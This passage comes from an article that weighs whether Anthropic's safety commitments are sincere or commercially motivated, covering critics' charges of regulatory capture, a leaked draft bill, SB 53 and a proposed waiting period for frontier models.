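Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were expensive and didn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". He suspected that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. A decision is good evidence of sincerity only if a purely commercial company in the same position would have decided otherwise. A company that released a dangerous hacking tool might face lawsuits and angry governments, so even a cynical company could have held Mythos back for a while.

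In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top works through imitation and doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He gave recruiting as an example. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He said those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Outsiders could check this by comparing when each company adopted a practice with where its job candidates were going. The account fits poorly with the comment about second place, since a company can set an example without being first.

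### Regulation that suits the regulated

Critics also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. Karpf argues that everything Amodei proposed in September would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He also predicted that embedded evaluators would become either poorly paid apprentices hoping for a job at the company or people with a stake in its success. METR has since published several unwelcome findings about Anthropic, which counts somewhat against that prediction, though Anthropic can still withdraw METR's access.

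Others think the warnings themselves benefit the companies. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from current harms, such as the use of AI in war. Her comments appear in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), along with the companies' responses. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

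The draft bill that leaked in October is the best evidence for the charge. Calvin thought it would stop states from blocking dangerous AI and make it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things that Anthropic wanted. He said the ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wasn't persuaded. He wrote that a draft shows what a company is asking for, even though nobody expects it to contain the company's ideal law.

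Other evidence suggests the opposite. Amodei says that Anthropic pushed for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, when AI regulation was very unpopular. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Trump, whose administration would write or block any federal rules, has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX". A company that cared only about influence in Washington would have had good reason to avoid talking about these risks.

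The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would be an unusual rule for a captured regulator to impose. If the law covered the same models as Anthropic's own 14-day rule, it would apply only to models that advance the frontier. The leading company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its best model to build the next one, while a follower whose model didn't advance the frontier would not have to wait. Amodei proposed this when Anthropic had a good claim to be the leading company.
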